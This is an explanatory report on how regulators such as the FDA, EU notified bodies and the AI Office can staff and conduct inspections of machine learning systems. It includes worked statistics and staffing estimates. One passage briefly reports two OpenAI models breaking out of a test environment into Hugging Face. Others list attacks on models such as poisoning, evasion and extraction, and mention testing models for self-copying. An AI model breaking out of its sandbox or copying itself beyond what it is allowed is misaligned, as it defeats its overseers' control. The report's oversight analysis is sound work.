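# Building technical capacity inside regulatory inspectorates to examine machine learning systems

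## Who inspects machine learning systems, and what an inspection involves

Governments leave much of the work of protecting people from unsafe products and badly run firms to specialised regulators, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States or the data protection authorities and banking supervisors of Europe. The inspectorate is the part of a regulator, or of a body acting for it, that checks whether firms and products comply with the law. An inspection is any such official examination, whether the inspector visits a factory or reads a file at a desk. Some inspections, known as premarket review, take place before a product goes on sale. Others take place later, on a schedule or because something went wrong.

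Inspectorates built their methods around machinery, laboratory records and accounts. Much of what they now examine depends on machine learning, such as software that reads medical scans, models that decide who gets a loan, and programs that sort job applications. Examining these systems takes skills that inspectorates did not previously hire for. How a regulator can acquire those skills depends on what its inspectors do and where machine learning makes their work harder.

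### Why a machine learning system is hard to inspect

Ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. A machine learning system includes both software that learns its behaviour from data and the product or process that the software serves. For example, to build a program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, developers collect, say, 100,000 scans that radiologists have already labelled. An automatic procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers agree with the radiologists' as often as possible. This procedure is called training, and it produces a model. The developers test the model on scans that they kept out of the training and count its mistakes. Nobody writes down a rule for what a collapsed lung looks like, and reading the numbers will not reveal one. The European Commission acknowledges in its overview *AI Act* that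 it is often impossible to find out why such a system reached a particular decision.

A boiler inspector can measure the thickness of a wall and compare it with the drawing, and an auditor can add up a ledger. For a machine learning model, the nearest equivalent to the drawing is the data it learned from. If all the training scans came from two hospitals that use the same type of scanner, the model may do badly at a third hospital, and reading the code line by line would not reveal this.

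The product can also change after approval. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards. But a manufacturer may want to retrain its model on new scans every few months. Even an unchanged model can get worse when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients, a problem called drift. For planned changes, the FDA lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan that sets out what it will modify and how it will assess each modification. Changes that stay within the plan need no new submission, so part of the judgement moves from the reviewer who approves the plan to whoever later checks that the firm kept to it.

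Inspectors also read the technical documentation that a firm must keep on how it built, tested and monitored its system, and they are good at this. Suppose the file for the X-ray program reports 915 correct answers on 1,000 test scans. The program could have been right on 855 of 900 scans from one make of scanner (95%) but only 60 of 100 from another (60%). A hospital that owns the second make could then expect wrong answers on about 40% of its scans, even though everything in the file is true.

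### The inspectors and what they may demand

Two groups of FDA staff deal with machine learning systems, device reviewers and field investigators. Device reviewers decide on applications before sale. By June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, the agency had authorised about 1,450 devices that use artificial intelligence, most of them through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take the "de novo" route, and the riskiest devices need full premarket approval with clinical evidence. Reviewers work mostly from the manufacturer's own test results, but they can ask for more data and put the review on hold until it arrives. Field investigators visit the firm and examine its quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing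 and changing devices. They may enter at reasonable times, look at and copy records, and ask for records ahead of a visit or instead of one.

When the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee wants a factory or clinical trial checked, the agency coordinates the visit and national medicines authorities supply the inspectors. They inspect medicines, so they encounter machine learning as part of a process, perhaps in a model that controls a tablet line or one that measures tumours on trial scans. They can see plant records and trial data. The committee considers their report when it gives its opinion on the medicine, and the national authority keeps control of the manufacturing licence.

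A notified body is an organisation that an EU state designates to assess products before sale. It is usually a private company paid by the manufacturer. For medical devices, it reads the technical documentation, audits the manufacturer at least once a year and makes an unannounced visit at least once every five years. It cannot fine anyone, but it can withhold or withdraw the certificate without which the device may not be sold. The EU's 2024 AI Act gives notified bodies further powers. They get full access to the training and test data where the task requires it. If the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy them, they must run adequate tests themselves, and as a last resort they can demand access to the model and its parameters.

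Financial supervisors, such as the European Central Bank for the large banks of the euro area, focus more on the firm than on any product. They can require information, question staff and inspect premises. Unlike the other inspectorates, they can also make a bank hold more capital if they distrust its models. They also have a role under the AI Act. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, points out that a separate authority may carry out the checks on financial institutions.

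Data protection authorities enforce the General Data Protection Regulation, which applies only to the processing of personal data. They can order a firm to hand over information, audit it, enter its premises, ban the processing, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Act added two more kinds of inspector. Each EU state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can access documentation, data sets and source code, monitor remotely, order corrections and impose penalties, and anyone may complain to them. They can access source code only after checks on data and documents have proved insufficient. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose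 AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms build into their products. Since 2 August 2026 it has also had sole charge of most systems that a firm builds on its own general-purpose model, and of systems inside the very largest online platforms and search engines.

### One inspection, from notice to finding

An FDA inspection of the X-ray program's maker can serve as an example, since the stages would be much the same for the other inspectors. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, sets out each stage for the AI Office.

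For a routine inspection, the investigator normally calls ahead, then presents credentials and a written notice on arrival. The AI Office has to tell the firm the subject and purpose of the inspection, the fines for false answers and the firm's right to go to the EU's Court of Justice. It must also inform the authority of the country concerned beforehand. The inspectorate first needs machine learning knowledge before the visit, when it decides what to ask for. A request for "everything on the algorithm" is likely to produce either thousands of pages or only marketing material.

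A better document request specifies a list of every model version with its release date, the origin of the training and test data, the test report for each version, the change control plan, the complaints, and the results of monitoring in hospitals. Any trained inspector can check whether these documents exist and are dated and signed. It takes a specialist to notice that the firm put different scans of the same patients into both the training and the test data, which inflated the test results.

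At this stage the AI Office can make a simple request, which the firm may decline, or issue a formal decision, which the firm must comply with. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a recent Commission request to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. In one earlier incident, two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. An inspection that ends with documents depends on what developers choose to declare. Uuk also summarises an open letter which argues that the most demanding duties on these developers rest on such declarations, and whose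 signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

The investigator then interviews staff, and might ask the quality manager, a data scientist and the person who handles complaints the same question: who decided that version 3.2 was good enough to release, and on what evidence? Differences between the answers are often more useful than the answers themselves. If the data scientist replies that accuracy held steady after retraining, an inspector who knows the subject will ask whether it fell for any group of patients.

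Inspectors' skill in sampling records transfers badly to machine learning systems. An investigator who pulls 30 complaint files and finds them all in order has learned something about how the firm handles complaints, but learns much less from finding no mistakes in 30 of the program's past readings. If *n* randomly chosen cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which is 10% for 30 cases. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 error-free cases for each type of scanner or group of patients that matters.

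Testing means running the system, preferably on data the firm has never seen. An inspectorate without specialists cannot do this, because someone must find suitable, reliably labelled scans, run the version of the model that hospitals use, and judge whether a poor result could be due to chance. Some laws already allow for such testing. The AI Office, for example, can order a firm to give access to its system and explain it, require it to preserve data, and bring in independent experts and auditors.

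The investigator then writes up the findings. At the end of an FDA inspection, the firm receives a list of observations on Form 483, and a longer report follows. The AI Office sends the firm its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering, and the firm can see the file and respond. Specialists have to help investigators draft the findings, because they have to link each one to a specific duty. For example, "The firm's procedure requires a separate test for each make of scanner, and the firm has no such test for version 3.2" would probably withstand a challenge from the firm's lawyers, but "The model is biased" would not.

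The last stage is corrective action, which may or may not resolve the case. A firm that wants the FDA to consider its reply before deciding on a warning letter has 15 working days to send one. The AI Office can set a deadline for compliance, make a firm's own commitments binding, and impose fines, plus daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a firm that still does not comply. An inspector can check a correction to a machine by going back to look at the new guard rail, but a retrained model is in effect a new model, and somebody has to judge new tests of it. If the X-ray firm retrains its model to do better on the second scanner, for example, the model may do worse on the first.

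### The European timetable and the authorities in place

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to high-risk AI systems. Some of these stand alone, such as programs that score exams, sort CVs or rate borrowers. Others are part of a product that already needs outside assessment, as the X-ray program does. The EU adopted the amending regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July. The main dates are now as follows.

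| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers; deadline for states to designate authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office enforcement powers over those developers; duty to tell people they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material |
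| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for standalone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

The AI Office can require documents, access to models for evaluation, corrective measures and withdrawal from the market, and it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and to use its formal powers only when these do not settle a case.

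The amendment moved the date back by sixteen months for standalone systems. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards and the late establishment of national authorities as reasons, so the lack of inspectorates has already helped delay the law they are meant to enforce. A system that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, which would give inspectors a benchmark, but the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, lists only one such standard, on quality management. The delay also leaves inspectors with a mix of systems that are covered by the rules and systems that are not, because a high-risk system already on sale when the rules start to apply falls under them only if its design changes significantly. Inspectors will have to decide whether retraining on new data counts as such a change.

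A week before the August 2025 deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that 21 of the 27 member states had not yet put forward an implementing law and 13 had not announced any authority. It attributed the delays to disputes between ministries over who should get the powers, slow parliaments and, in Germany, an early election. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries, three of them still awaiting a final decision. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks designations by country, counted nine states that had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, one for market surveillance and one to oversee notified bodies. Twelve more had partly done so, and six had designated none.

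Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), has since announced that it was taking on the central role from 29 July. The June table marks Denmark as settled because of a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August that the country had still not named a supervisor. The sources may disagree because the agency named in the law had not begun to take complaints.

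Most European countries are spreading the work over regulators they already have. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, mapped 30 European countries and found that 67% do this, while 27% concentrate the work in one main body. The exact shares are uncertain, because the map counts the Netherlands as centralised while the Dutch draft law of April 2026 divides the work among ten authorities. The choice has a large effect on staffing. Cyprus has given everything to its Commissioner of Communications, who needs one team. Ireland has named 15 market surveillance authorities, and each will need somebody who can read a test report for a model, or an arrangement to borrow that person from another authority.

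## Working out which skills an inspection needs

The easier way to work out which skills an inspection needs is to split the examination of a single system into tasks and ask how far an ordinary inspector can take each one. The inspectorate can then hire, teach or borrow the skills needed for the rest. Asking a recruiter for "AI experts" is too vague, because someone who trains language models, someone who designs clinical studies and someone who tests software by attacking it could all apply. The inspection of one medical device might need each of them for two days.

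European notified bodies already expect manufacturers to work out which skills their staff need for AI. The first questions in Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a questionnaire from the European and German associations of notified bodies, are whether the manufacturer lists every role that deals with AI, identifies the skills each role needs, and keeps records to show that its staff have them. An inspectorate that asks firms these questions should be able to answer them about itself.

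### Seven tasks

Inspectors can take most of the tasks from existing guidance for medical products. The notified bodies' questionnaire covers a device from its intended use to its withdrawal from the market. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 describes the evidence a manufacturer should submit before sale. For medicines factories, inspectors can use *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an organisation through which medicines inspectorates align their methods. According to the European Commission, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with PIC/S.

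These documents differ in status, and none is binding on firms. Team-NB and IG-NB describe their list as neither complete nor mandatory, and they left the AI Act's requirements for a later revision. Team-NB (2026) still listed version 1.1 as active at the end of June. The FDA has made finishing its draft a priority for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

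Guidance is most limited for generative models, which produce text or images. Draft Annex 22 excludes them from critical manufacturing steps. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22: EMA Workshop on AI in GMP* reports that the EMA began to reconsider this exclusion after firms objected, and called a workshop for summer 2026. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking for views on how to evaluate generative devices and monitor them after sale.

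| Part of the examination | Evidence to ask for | A question any inspector can put | Who takes over, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use and risk | Statement of purpose, users and people affected; risk file; reasons for using machine learning at all | What happens to a person if the system is wrong, and who would notice? | A domain expert, when somebody must judge whether the listed harms are realistic and complete |
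| Training and test data | Sources, dates and sites; rules for leaving records out; who labelled the data and how | Could the same person appear in both the training and the test data? | An engineer, to search for duplicates and giveaways; a domain expert, to judge the labels |
| Measured performance | Test plan with pass marks; raw counts; a log of every test run | When did you set the pass mark, and how often did you run the test? | A statistician, when the decision depends on whether chance could explain the result |
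| Subgroups | Counts of right and wrong answers for each group | Which group has the fewest cases, and how many? | A statistician, for small groups or many comparisons; a domain expert, to name groups the firm left out |
| Security | List of attacks considered; results of attack tests; access records | Who can change the training data or copy the model? | A security engineer, as soon as somebody has to attempt an attack |
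| Change control | Version lists for data, code and model; change plan; retest reports | Which version do customers use today, and which one did you test? | An engineer, when the versions differ or the firm calls a change too small to retest |
| Monitoring for drift | Monitoring plan; thresholds; record of alarms and responses | What figure would make you withdraw the system, and how close has it come? | An engineer, to check what the monitor can detect; a statistician, to judge the thresholds |

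Most questions in the notified bodies' questionnaire are about whether the manufacturer has done, justified or documented something, because Team-NB and IG-NB chose to set requirements for the manufacturer's processes rather than the product. A generalist can therefore ask every question on the list. But a manufacturer can answer yes to all of them and still have a poor model, which is why the last column matters.

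An inspectorate often needs an expert in the manufacturing process before it needs a machine learning specialist. PIC/S makes such an expert responsible for describing a model's intended use and for its pass marks. It also expects the model to do at least as well as the process it replaces. A generalist can ask how many defective vials the human checkers missed, and a firm that never measured this has no basis for its pass mark.

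Inspectors need both old and new skills to check data. PIC/S expects a firm to keep test data under access control, log every access, and record which data it used for testing, when and how many times. Medicines inspectors have read such logs for decades. Labels are harder to check. The FDA calls the best available truth about each case the reference standard. Where clinicians supply it, the firm should report their number and qualifications, whether they judged independently and how much they disagreed. Any inspector can collect those facts, but it takes a radiologist to decide whether disagreement on 15% of scans is normal for a faint shadow on the lung or a sign of careless labelling.

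Inspectors who have examined hospital software usually check whether the firm has installed the latest security fixes, but this check is of limited use for a machine learning model. Team-NB and IG-NB point out that attacks on a model usually exploit weaknesses inherent in the algorithm, which a firm can repair only with difficulty or not at all. An attacker might add false examples to the training data (poisoning), alter an input so that the model misreads it (evasion), or query the model repeatedly to recover its training data or design (extraction).

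Much of change control depends on whether the model keeps learning after installation. Notified bodies do not consider a device that does so certifiable unless the manufacturer can keep it within the limits of what it validated. In the United States, a firm can have changes approved in advance, and the FDA's final guidance on this is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An engineer has to judge the changes that look harmless. For example, PIC/S treats a change in the physical objects a model examines as a change to be controlled, so a factory that switches to a new glass vial must either retest its inspection model or fully justify not doing so.

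For drift, the notified bodies ask whether data from the field still resemble the training data, at what threshold the firm acts, and whether the standard of truth is still current. An inspectorate that hires specialists for this task should not expect certainty from them. In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) went through two government checklists for buying AI and asked what qualified experts could verify, assuming enough of them were available. They concluded that monitoring one chosen measure is fairly easy, but that telling relevant changes from irrelevant ones was still a research problem, and that watching many measures at once risks swamping staff with false alarms.

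### One claim, four inspectors

Suppose a firm sells software that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. The firm claims in its brochure that the tool has a sensitivity of 92%, meaning that it finds 92% of the people who have the disease. According to the test report, it found 92 of 100 patients with melanoma, including 16 of the 20 with dark skin and 76 of the other 80.

A different 100 patients would have given a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a range of true sensitivities that fit the result:

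( p + z²/(2n) ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n )

Here *p* is the share found, *n* is the number of diseased patients and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 92 of 100, the numerator is 0.939 ± 0.057 and the denominator is 1.038, which gives a range of 85% to 96%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n ), is unreliable for small groups. For a tool that found 20 of 20 patients, it gives a range of 100% to 100%, although 20 patients are too few to show that the tool never misses a case. Wilson's formula gives 84% to 100%.

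| Patients with melanoma | Found | Sensitivity | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 of 100 | 92% | 85% to 96% |
| Dark skin | 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| Others | 76 of 80 | 95% | 88% to 98% |

A generalist inspector can put the formula in a spreadsheet and conclude that the brochure is correct but leaves out the most important number in the file, 20. The inspector then requests the signed test plan, the counts for every other group, the records of the eight missed patients, and the number of healthy people the tool flagged. The last figure matters because a tool that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. If one patient in 100 has melanoma and the tool wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones, among 10,000 patients it flags 92 with melanoma and 990 without it.

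The statistician starts from the middle row. Sixteen out of 20 is consistent with a tool that misses anywhere from one melanoma in twelve to two in five in this group. The difference between the two groups could still be real even though their ranges overlap. If the eight misses had fallen at random among the 100 patients, four or more would have landed in this group of 20 a little less than 5% of the time. That looks like evidence of a real gap, unless the firm compared ten groups and this one happened to come out worst. Ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

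So the statistician asks which groups the firm compared and when it chose them, and also asks for more patients. PIC/S wants every subgroup in a test to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence" but gives no number, so someone has to calculate one. With 250 patients and the same 80% result, the range would narrow to 75–84%.

The overall figure can also mislead, because the result can depend on the method used to calculate the range. If the firm had promised that the lower end would be at least 85%, it would narrowly pass with Wilson's formula but fail with the more cautious Clopper-Pearson method, which puts the lower end at 84.8%. A firm could therefore get a pass by choosing its method after seeing the data.

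None of this arithmetic helps if the photographs are misleading. The FDA warns that a model can learn from rulers when images of diseased skin include them. Doctors are more likely to lay a ruler beside a mole that worries them, so the model may be relying on their suspicion. The score would still look good, because the test photographs contain rulers too. An engineer would crop out the rulers and run the model again. If it found 81 of 100, the firm would have to withdraw its claim for every group. The engineer would also check whether any patients had photographs in both the training and test data, and ask how many pictures of dark skin the model had trained on.

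A dermatologist would ask to see the four missed melanomas. Melanoma is rarer in people with dark skin, and when it occurs it is more often on the palms, on the soles or under the nails. If all four were in those places and the training photographs show mostly backs and arms, the training data could explain the gap, and chance becomes a less convincing explanation. The dermatologist would also check that biopsies had confirmed the disease in all 100 patients, and would know that finding 250 melanoma patients with dark skin may take several hospitals or several countries. A miss rate of one in five is a far bigger problem if a family doctor relies on the tool to decide whom to refer than if a specialist consults it after examining the patient.

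Together they can write a finding that would survive a challenge: the firm sells the tool for all skin types but tested it on only 20 melanoma patients with dark skin, and the tool missed four of them. A reviewer who sees the file before the tool goes on sale can ask for more cases before deciding. An inspector who sees the file after that can check it against the instructions for use, which, according to the notified bodies' questionnaire, should name the patients for whom the tool is unsuitable and the factors that make it less accurate.

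### A credit model and a personal data case

A bank supervisor who examines a model that scores loan applicants faces the same seven tasks, but relies mostly on the bank's own checks. The main US text is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and excludes generative AI and AI agents.

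Data quality comes first. A bank learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, so its records lack repayment outcomes for those it rejected. A statistician may find the data complete and consistent, so the inspection also needs someone who knows lending to ask about the rejected applicants. According to *In data we trust?* (2026), from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, dependence on outside suppliers worsens problems with data privacy, quality and security. A generalist can ask which data the bank buys and what it may check at the supplier.

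Explainability matters because American law entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank cannot usefully examine the theory underlying some models, and suggests using measures of interpretability or comparison with other models instead. An engineer can judge whether an explanation tool describes what the model does, but a consumer credit examiner is better placed to judge whether an applicant would understand a reason such as "insufficient account depth".

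The third element is independent validation. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed. An examiner without a statistics degree can test for this by asking the bank to name the last model its validators delayed or altered. If the bank says there has never been one, the examiner should bring in a specialist to repeat part of the validation.

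Suppose the bank expected 120 of the 4,000 borrowers in one score band (3%) to default, and 168 did. A statistician who assumed that borrowers default independently would call the model wrong, because chance would rarely move the count by more than about 20. But when a large local employer closes, many borrowers can default for the same reason. A credit expert has to judge whether the extra defaults reflect a flaw in the model or a local downturn, which determines whether the bank should rebuild the model or hold more capital.

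American examiners now have less written material to rely on. *Model Risk Management* (April 2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdrew the examiners' handbook on model risk and the 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies add that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices that stem from poorly managed models. An examiner who finds a weak validation must therefore show what harm it does, which takes more skill than pointing to a missing document.

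In a data protection inspection, the generalist is often a lawyer and can get further alone. The French authority, the CNIL, sets out the starting points in *AI: ensuring GDPR compliance*, an undated guide that uses GPT-3 and BERT as its examples of large models. A firm must fix the purpose of its system in advance, have a legal basis for the personal data it trains on, collect no more than the purpose requires, and treat training and everyday operation as separate uses of the data. The CNIL also recommends documenting where the data came from and how the firm sampled and cleaned it. A lawyer can ask about each of these points and judge most of the answers.

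One CNIL case shows where a lawyer's judgement should prevail over an engineer's. To study prostate cancer, a pharmaceutical laboratory wanted the records of all active patients at several medical centres. Hundreds of millions of records belonged to people without the disease, including women. A data scientist might well have approved the request, because a model needs healthy examples to learn from, but the CNIL refused it as disproportionate.

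By contrast, few lawyers can test whether somebody can get personal data back out of a finished model, and the legal conclusion depends on the result. The CNIL does not treat a model trained on personal data as personal data by default. But if an attack does extract personal data from the model, this may be a data breach. The firm must then withdraw the model as soon as possible, and notify the authority if people's rights are likely to be at risk.

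In one version, called membership inference, an engineer gives the model some records that the firm used for training and similar ones that it did not, and measures whether the model responds more confidently to the training records. With 500 of each, guessing would sort about 500 of the 1,000 correctly. If the engineer sorts 620 correctly, the model has retained some information about individuals. The lawyer then has to decide what this means legally, and before ordering a remedy should know that correcting or deleting a training record does not change a model the firm has already built.

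### The profiles the AI Office advertised

In July 2026 the European Commission published *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, a call for about 40 staff in 2027, on initial one-year contracts, to help enforce the AI Act. It has four profiles: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Commission divides the technology specialists into ten kinds, which the last column below matches to the tasks of an inspection.

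| Specialist sought | Experience the Commission lists | Where it would help an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | Training language and image models, AI agents | Training data, measured performance |
| AI software engineering | Complex AI systems and running them in production | Change control, drift |
| Sociotechnical | Experiments and surveys on AI's effects on society | Intended use and risk, subgroups |
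| AI security | Protecting model weights, security audits, attack tests | Security |
| AI safety | Model evaluations, interpretability, adversarial attacks | Measured performance, security |
| Technical project management | Coordinating specialists from several fields | Keeping the case together |
| AI audit and compliance | Auditing systems against legal requirements | Intended use and risk, change control |
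| AI risk areas | Loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cyber; manipulation | Intended use and risk |
| AI infrastructure | Chips and computing for training and operating models | Establishing how much computing a firm used |
| Foresight and quantitative analysis | Forecasting, economics, game theory | Choosing what to inspect |

None of the ten is a statistician. Some of the machine learning, sociotechnical and quantitative recruits will no doubt know statistics, but the Commission does not ask for experience in designing tests or judging small samples. The AI Office will need that experience, because a model's score on a set of test questions varies with the choice of questions, just as sensitivity varies with the choice of patients.

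The domain experts on the list specialise in large-scale dangers, and none are doctors or lending specialists. That fits the Office's main job of supervising general-purpose models, but fits less well with its newer responsibility for products that firms build on their own models. If a developer sells a health adviser based on its own chatbot, the Office will have to borrow a clinician to examine it.

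The call also requires legal officers to have hands-on experience of compliance monitoring, audits or investigations, while for technology specialists experience of regulatory supervision is only an advantage. The Commission will probably get stronger engineers this way, but most of them will have to learn on the job how to conduct an inspection.

### Whether specialists miss what inspectors notice

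An experienced inspector could object that people who each look at one part of a file will miss what is wrong with the whole. PIC/S expects a firm to approve its test plan and pass marks before testing starts. In the melanoma case, a statistician may check every interval in the report without noticing that the plan and the results carry the same date. Someone who has compared dates on batch records for ten years would probably notice this before reading the results, and would also wonder why nine of the twelve complaints came from one clinic.

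Shen and colleagues warn of the "danger in living exclusively inside the data". They describe healthcare algorithms that predicted patients' costs without bias, but whose users treated cost as a measure of illness. Members of minority groups had less access to care, so they cost less and seemed healthier than they were. A specialist who compared predicted with actual costs would have passed such a model. Inspectors also need knowledge of hospitals to question why cost was chosen.

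Experienced inspectors can also miss faults, because an orderly file reassures them. The melanoma firm's file could be orderly even while its model was relying on rulers in the images. Inspectors and engineers miss different things, which is the argument for putting them on one team. The AI Office plans to work in multidisciplinary case teams, and PIC/S asks firms for close cooperation between process experts, quality staff, data scientists and IT. Neither gives figures on how many more faults such teams find, so the case for them is plausible but rests on reasoning rather than measured results.

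Mixed teams can also go wrong when their members use the same word differently. Machine learning engineers often use "validation" for the tuning of a model during development, while for the FDA it means objective evidence that a finished product meets the needs of its intended use. When an engineer tells an investigator that the firm "validated the model on 5,000 images", the firm may not yet have done the test the investigator is looking for. Members can also defer to each other too much. If the investigator assumes that the engineer has checked the data, and the engineer assumes that the investigator would have mentioned any complaints, nobody compares the data with the complaints.

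The FDA recommends that the people who label medical data judge each case without knowing one another's decisions. An inspection team can easily do the same by having each member write down a conclusion before the first meeting. Specialists should read the complaints as well as the test report. The Federal Reserve's conditions for effective challenge also apply within the team, because a junior statistician has the expertise but not the standing to challenge the lead inspector if the lead can overrule them without giving a reason.

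Most authorities could not put four people on every file, so the inspectorate has to decide in advance when to bring in a second or third person. It can write into its procedures that a subgroup with fewer than 50 diseased patients goes to the statistician, a change that the firm did not retest goes to the engineer, and any claim about a group of patients the inspector has never dealt with goes to a clinician. These rules can later be a starting point for a competency framework, a table of the skills each role needs.

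## Estimating how many specialists an inspectorate needs

Rules on when to call in a statistician or an engineer also determine how often that will happen, and so how many of them the inspectorate needs. Calculating staff numbers from this workload can show whether 20 more inspections a year would take one more person or three, and a sceptical finance ministry can check each input. A manager who starts from the posts the budget allows, or from the size of a comparable agency, may arrive at a good number but will not know how many more people extra inspections would require.

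### From cases to posts

An inspectorate can make a basic estimate of the specialists it needs by multiplying the number of cases a year by the specialist hours each case takes, then dividing by the hours one person can spend on cases in a year. The result is in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year.

Suppose a medical device inspectorate expects to carry out 120 inspections of machine learning systems a year, and each takes 150 hours of specialist time on top of the lead inspector's, for a total of 18,000 specialist hours. A full-time job has about 2,080 paid hours a year, but 48 days of leave, public holidays and sickness reduce them to about 1,700. If meetings, courses, travel and advice to colleagues take another 30%, each specialist has about 1,200 hours for cases. The inspectorate therefore needs the equivalent of 15 full-time specialists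 (18,000 divided by 1,200).

Whom to hire depends on how the 150 hours divide among the professions. The inspectorate can estimate this from the tasks that its procedures assign to each of them, for example:

| Specialist | Hours per inspection | Hours per year | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineer | 70 | 8,400 | 7 |
| Statistician | 30 | 3,600 | 3 |
| Domain expert, such as a radiologist | 30 | 3,600 | 3 |
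| Security engineer | 20 | 2,400 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 18,000 | 15 |

A team of two security engineers is fragile. If each has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, there is a 28% chance that the inspectorate loses at least half the capacity it planned for.

Turnover also raises the total, because recruits cannot carry a full load at first. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has collected training times from the FDA. In GAO's *FDA's Oversight Responsibilities* (2026), FDA officials put the time to train a clinical research investigator fully at two to three years, and a food investigator at about two. A corrected formula takes this into account:

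Posts = ( cases × hours per case ÷ productive hours ) ÷ ( 1 − L × T × (1 − R) )

Here *L* is the share of staff who leave each year, *T* is the number of years before a recruit is fully productive, and *R* is the share of a full workload that a recruit handles until then. If 15% of staff leave each year, training takes two and a half years and recruits work at half capacity, about 37.5% of the team is in training at any time. The team therefore loses 18.75% of its capacity, and 15 ÷ 0.8125 is about 18.5, or about 19 posts.

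The formula slightly overstates the number of people in training, since some recruits leave before they finish. It also omits the months when posts are vacant. If each vacancy takes six months to fill, the inspectorate needs about 7.5% more posts, which more than offsets the overstatement. Nineteen is a reasonable working estimate, though an inspectorate whose experienced staff spend much of their time teaching would need a few more.

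### The assumption that moves the answer most

The next table varies one input at a time. The ranges are illustrative, but an inspectorate that has never done this work would have little basis for narrower ones.

| Input | Range tried | Posts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per inspection | 75 to 300 | 9 to 37 |
| Inspections per year | 90 to 150 | 14 to 23 |
| Share of staff leaving each year | 5% to 30% | 16 to 24 |
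| Productive hours per person | 1,400 to 1,000 | 16 to 22 |
| Recruits' share of a full workload | 75% to 25% | 17 to 21 |
| Training time | 1 to 3 years | 16 to 19 |

Hours per inspection matter most, because the number of specialists needed rises in direct proportion to them and nobody knows them well. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much labour each part of an audit takes for one advanced general-purpose model. The experts estimated that one person would need two to eight weeks to collect evidence on the developer's quality management and one to four weeks for its risk management. Together that is 120 to 480 hours, a fourfold range, for the part of the audit that consists mostly of paperwork.

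Testing takes far more staff time. The experts expected that, if the risks of advanced AI prove high, each of four kinds of test would soon occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, for a total of 40 to 400 staff-months per model. In one, specialists in weapons or other dangers question the model at length. In another, engineers probe it for abilities such as copying itself. The other two examine how people behave when they use the model and how the model affects society. Judging the results would take 3 to 20 staff-months.

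Whether an inspectorate runs its own tests or reviews someone else's can change the estimate more than tenfold, so it has to choose before it calculates how many specialists it needs. The same choice arises for a program that reads X-rays, though such a program needs much less testing than a general-purpose model. An engineer can read the firm's test report in a day. Repeating the test requires several hundred labelled scans from hospitals that the firm has never worked with, and finding them could take a month.

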